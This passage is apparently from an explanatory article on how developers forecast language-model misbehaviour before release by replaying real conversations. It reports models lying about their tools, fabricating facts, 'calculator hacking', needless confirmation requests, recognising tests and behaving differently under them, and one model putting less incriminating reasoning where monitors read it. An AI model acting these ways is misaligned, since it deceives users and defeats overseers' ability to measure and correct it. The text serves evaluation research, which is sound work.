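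The second check requires records of both good and bad agent behavior. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) presents a dataset for measuring how much simulated users differ from real ones. According to Chen, it contains 4,146 conversations about buying clothes, some with a deliberately poor shopping assistant. Testers can therefore check whether simulated shoppers become as frustrated with a bad assistant as people did.

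The company doesn't have to repeat all of its first human conversations for every new version of the agent. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the full benchmark with simulators and having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. At the rates in the table, 100 human conversations would cost about €500. If the old correction predicts their results poorly, the company should collect new anchors in the strata where the predictions were furthest off.

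## Predicting a language model's behaviour from replayed conversations

Simulated customers tend to be too polite and too patient because a language model writes their messages. OpenAI avoids this problem by replaying real users' messages to an unreleased model, a method it calls *deployment simulation*. It uses the method to predict the rate of a given misbehaviour after release, such as the number of replies per 100,000 in which the model lies about its tools.

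### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent user messages and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind, let a language model grade the replies, and record each rate as the forecast.
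5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

In the paper's notation, r(X → Y) is the rate at which model X misbehaves when it continues conversations that people had with model Y, and r(X) is X's rate in real use. GPT-5.2 came before GPT-5.4 in this series, so the forecast for GPT-5.4 is r(5.4 → 5.2), which should match r(5.4).

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business customers, API use, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results don't cover all use. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 concern disallowed content, such as hate or harassment. Most of the others concern deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

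Each replay stops after one reply, although a real user might react to the new model's answer in a way that changes the rest of the conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The main analysis uses the second set.

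### Direction and size of the changes

One comparison was with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations selected because earlier models had misbehaved in them. The prompts cover nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 changes in real rates over three releases. Thirteen of these changes were by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 (92%), and the Challenging Prompts predicted it for 7 (54%).

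Three of the prompts' six misses were ties. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no direction of change, and Williams and colleagues counted the ties as wrong. When the prompts did predict a direction, they were right 7 times out of 10. Over all 27 changes, including the small ones, the simulation was right 20 times and the prompts 16 times. The simulation's advantage is plausible, but it is based on few cases.

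The simulation predicts whether a behaviour will become more or less common by comparing its simulated rates in the older and newer models. If the replay halves both rates, the predicted direction doesn't change. Forecasting the rate itself is harder because there is no comparison to cancel the error. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, equivalent to forecasting 15 or 6.7 when the real rate is 10.

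Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 100 to 200. Like the correlations for simulated robots, it would be the same if every forecast were too low by the same factor. It also depends heavily on the large differences between categories. For example, GPT-5.4 produced extremist content in 4.6 of 100,000 replies and fabricated facts in 322. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast instead gives 0.87.

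### No overall gain over unchanged rates

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the simple alternative of using the previous model's rate. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the number of cases later observed. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the results did not support the hypothesis that it would be more accurate overall.

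These are six of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

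The forecast for lying about tools would have been a valuable warning, because the rate tripled. For fabricated facts, the simulation predicted a large improvement, but the real rate got worse. A few frequent behaviours like these dominate the average score. Williams and colleagues first entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and correcting this one number raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

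The simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Before release, a developer doesn't know which categories will change that much.

The Challenging Prompts forecast real-world rates less accurately than the simulation did. To convert failures on these difficult prompts into real-world rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales for each category. Each line had two parameters and was fitted to only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. The simulation was more accurate than the fitted lines in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this as a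 confirmed result because they had corrected the lines after seeing the outcomes.

### Two sources of error

The largest miss was *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find out where such errors come from, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after its release. This splits the error into two factors:

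r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4) ]

In the first bracket, the model and the simulated environment are the same and only the conversation openings differ, so it measures the effect of using openings from conversations people had with an older model. In the second bracket, the model and the population of openings are the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the environment, such as a search tool that works differently in the replay.

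With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from that used to serve real users, which they have since fixed. The two sources of error can also offset each other, so a good forecast does not prove that both are small.

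Conversation openings change even while the model stays the same. In the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve predictions, but OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during these periods, which could explain part of the variation.

### Correcting the forecast with the old model's replay

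The split requires real conversations with the new model, which do not exist before its release. But the developer can replay the old model on its own conversations and compare the resulting rate with the old model's real rate. This comparison provides a reference point for the environment's error.

Suppose, as an invented illustration, that the old model misbehaves in 10 of 100,000 real replies but in only 5 of 100,000 when it replays its own conversations. The replay halves the rate, so the developer doubles the new model's forecast, say from 8 to 16. In general,

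corrected forecast = r(new → old) × r(old) / r(old → old)

This also equals the old model's real rate multiplied by the simulated change, much as the delta-change method adds simulated warming to a recorded temperature.

Williams and colleagues mention a "fixed bias term" in their simulation but do not try correcting for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.4's real rates with those from a replay of that model's own conversations. It warns that the estimates sometimes have significant biases, but reports the pre-release forecasts for GPT-5.5 uncorrected.

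The published rates allow a rough test for the nine categories that the Challenging Prompts cover. For each older model, Williams and colleagues list a real rate and a simulated one, which apparently comes from replaying its own conversations. Here are five of the 27 corrected forecasts:

| Behaviour and new model | Old model, real | Old model, replayed | Forecast | Corrected forecast | New model, real |
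|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, GPT-5.1 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 38.6 | 44.9 | 70.4 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.2 | 70.4 | 34.2 | 29.2 | 60.1 | 56.0 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.4 | 56.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 54.4 | 63.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 | 13.2 | 19.7 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism, GPT-5.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The replay understated harassment for every older model, and the correction brought all three harassment forecasts closer to the real rate. For extremism, the correction factor was based on roughly one flagged reply in the replay, and applying it changed a forecast that was too low by a factor of 1.5 to one too low by a factor of about 10. Over all 27 forecasts, the correction improved 13, worsened 13 and left one unchanged. The geometric mean error was a factor of about 1.65 with or without the correction.

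The correction reduced the typical error from 1.61 to 1.46 among the 16 forecasts for which both of the old model's rates were at least 10 per 100,000. Reusing the old model's real rate would have given an error of 1.56. The correction looks useful for common behaviours, but the cut-off of 10 comes from the same data, so the result would need confirming on the next release.

Even at that frequency, the factor is imprecise. In the invented example, 200,000 conversations would yield about 20 real cases and 10 replayed ones, and the 95% interval for the factor of 2 would run from about 0.9 to 4.3.

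A precise correction factor can still be wrong for the new model. If the old model's rate is too low because a search tool fails in the replay, and the new model searches three times as often, the failure affects the new model more. The error may also add cases instead of multiplying them. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations creates false reports of fabricated facts, perhaps at different rates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If a replay adds 5 false cases per 100,000 for both models, an old model with a real rate of 10 shows 15, and a new one with a real rate of 20 shows 25. Multiplying by the old model's ratio gives 25 × 10/15, or about 17, while subtracting 5 gives the correct rate of 20. With only one older model for comparison, the developer can't tell whether the error adds cases or multiplies them.

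### Simulating the tools

Replaying a chat is fairly simple, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read and change files. The developer can't let an unreleased model work on live systems, since it could do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex.

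The tool simulator could consult four sources:

- the record of the original run, which contains the real responses to identical or similar calls
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run harmless commands
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

A judge model then saw the real ending of a task and a simulated one in random order and had to pick the real one. Without the four sources, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of cases. With all four, it did so in 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

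This is impressive for such a complicated environment, but it applies to one judge. Williams and colleagues had alternately improved the simulator's and the judge's instructions over eight rounds, so a different judge might notice something that this one missed. The record of the original run also helps least when the new model takes a very different path, which is when a forecast is most needed. Comparing simulated rates with known ones is a more direct check. OpenAI reported that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its misbehaviour rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones.

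### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors cannot access OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They had three models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models misbehaved less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

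*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines where public chats fail as a substitute. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most tied to work with tools as for the others. Most WildChat conversations are short and contain no such work. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

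Auditors usually can't see a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, roughly tripling, because a grader can hardly tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing them.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Their ranking almost matched that of Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, for the 11 models that both covered. The judge was an OpenAI model, and they acknowledge that it may favour OpenAI's other models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. They had no real rates from the other companies to check the comparison against.

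A company could help auditors without publishing private conversations by releasing the real misbehaviour rates of its older models. Auditors could then compare these with the same models' rates on WildChat to calculate correction factors, which they would need to treat as cautiously as the factors above.

### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Even when a test has the right topics and level of difficulty, a model can recognise it from a small detail, such as an unusual file name. A large-scale correction leaves such details unchecked, and here they can change the overall result.

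Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 99% of test conversations as tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.01%. If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in real conversations will be 0.95%, or 95 times as high.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from real use or a test. They also searched the chains of thought for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about who might be grading or monitoring it.

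| Source of conversation | Classified as a test | States that it is in an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Scheming means pursuing hidden goals, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. Across the conventional tests, the share that the classifier labelled as tests ranged from 98.9% to 100%. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

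In the forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, one reply notes that models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. Replays without simulated tools may contain fewer such surprises than real use does, which could explain the replay's two lower rates of awareness in the reasoning.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In an actual forecast, the new model continues conversations containing an older model's replies, and it might notice the change of style. GPT-5.4 was forecast to state that it was in a test at a rate of 2.7 per 100,000, close to the real rate of 2.2, which suggests that the effect is not large. But these rates count only suspicions that the model wrote down.

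Models often don't say that they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models, and these distinguished tests from real use. Yet more than 93.9% of the models' responses received the lowest possible score for mentioning a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a comparison like that of Williams and colleagues for Beam, another developer's model. Beam mentioned being in a test about as often in its safety evaluations as in real use, except in a jailbreak test. The report warns that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

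There is also evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which explicit reasoning about being in a test could reduce a model's covert actions, and removing this reasoning could increase them.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well models distinguish tests from real use, corrects for which model generated each conversation. If one model wrote most of the test conversations and another most of the real ones, a classifier could succeed by recognising the writer. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem because GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in every row of the table. A scoring guide in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) counts a suspicion of being tested even if the model states it in only one of several attempts, because the model may have had the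 same suspicion in the others without mentioning it.

Simulated conversations can also be unrealistic even when their scores agree fairly well with real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared fully simulated customers with real ones for four versions of a customer-service agent. The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.74, and the simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. But real customers wrote no more than 50 words in 89.0% of conversations, compared with only 22.4% for simulated customers. Human judges correctly recognised 42 of 50 real conversations and 35 of 50 simulated ones.

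Making a simulated environment more realistic cannot remove every clue that it is a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which uses real coding sessions from the institute's own staff as a reference, distinguishes clues in the environment from clues in the task itself. However realistic the simulated files look, the model could reasonably suspect a test if the task would give it an opportunity for serious sabotage and nobody currently uses models for such work.

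### Behaviour without anchors

Deployment simulation can measure misbehaviour only if it occurs often enough to be counted in the replayed conversations. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. If it does not appear, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3 per million, or 30 times the true rate.

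Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. A kind that occurred in 1 of 35,000 replies would have appeared about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. This suggests they missed nothing that common, provided their search finds every kind that appears at least ten times. The only positive evidence that it does is one kind of misbehaviour, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. A later search of simulated conversations showed that the method would have found it before that model's release.

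Williams and colleagues suggest looking for rare failures by oversampling risky conversations and weighting the results. This works only if the old conversations contain situations that can trigger the failure. If a new model can control a program that no earlier model could use, people will give it tasks that are missing from the old records, and weighting cannot correct for missing tasks.

The graders add further uncertainty, because the simulation predicts how many cases they will report, and their error rates may differ between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many reports of more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, which its monitors read. If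 the monitors caught nearly all of Sol's serious cases but only half of Astra's, reports would fall by about half even if behaviour had not improved. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so some of the improvement is probably real, but the two counts alone aren't enough to tell how much.

Evaluation awareness is a problem for those other tests. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that this limited what its tests could show.

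Nobody can deliberately collect real reference measurements for the most dangerous behaviour. A developer can't give an unreleased model access to a real power grid to find out how often the model would sabotage it, and waiting for real cases after release means accepting the harm. Developers therefore have to rely on evidence from milder behaviour. When GPT-5.5 replayed internal coding tasks, OpenAI rated each reply for misalignment from 0 to 4. It rated 0.01% of replies at level 3 and none at level 4. Estimating the rate of level 4 from the lower levels would require an assumption about how mild and severe misbehaviour are related, and there were no real level 4 cases to check it against.
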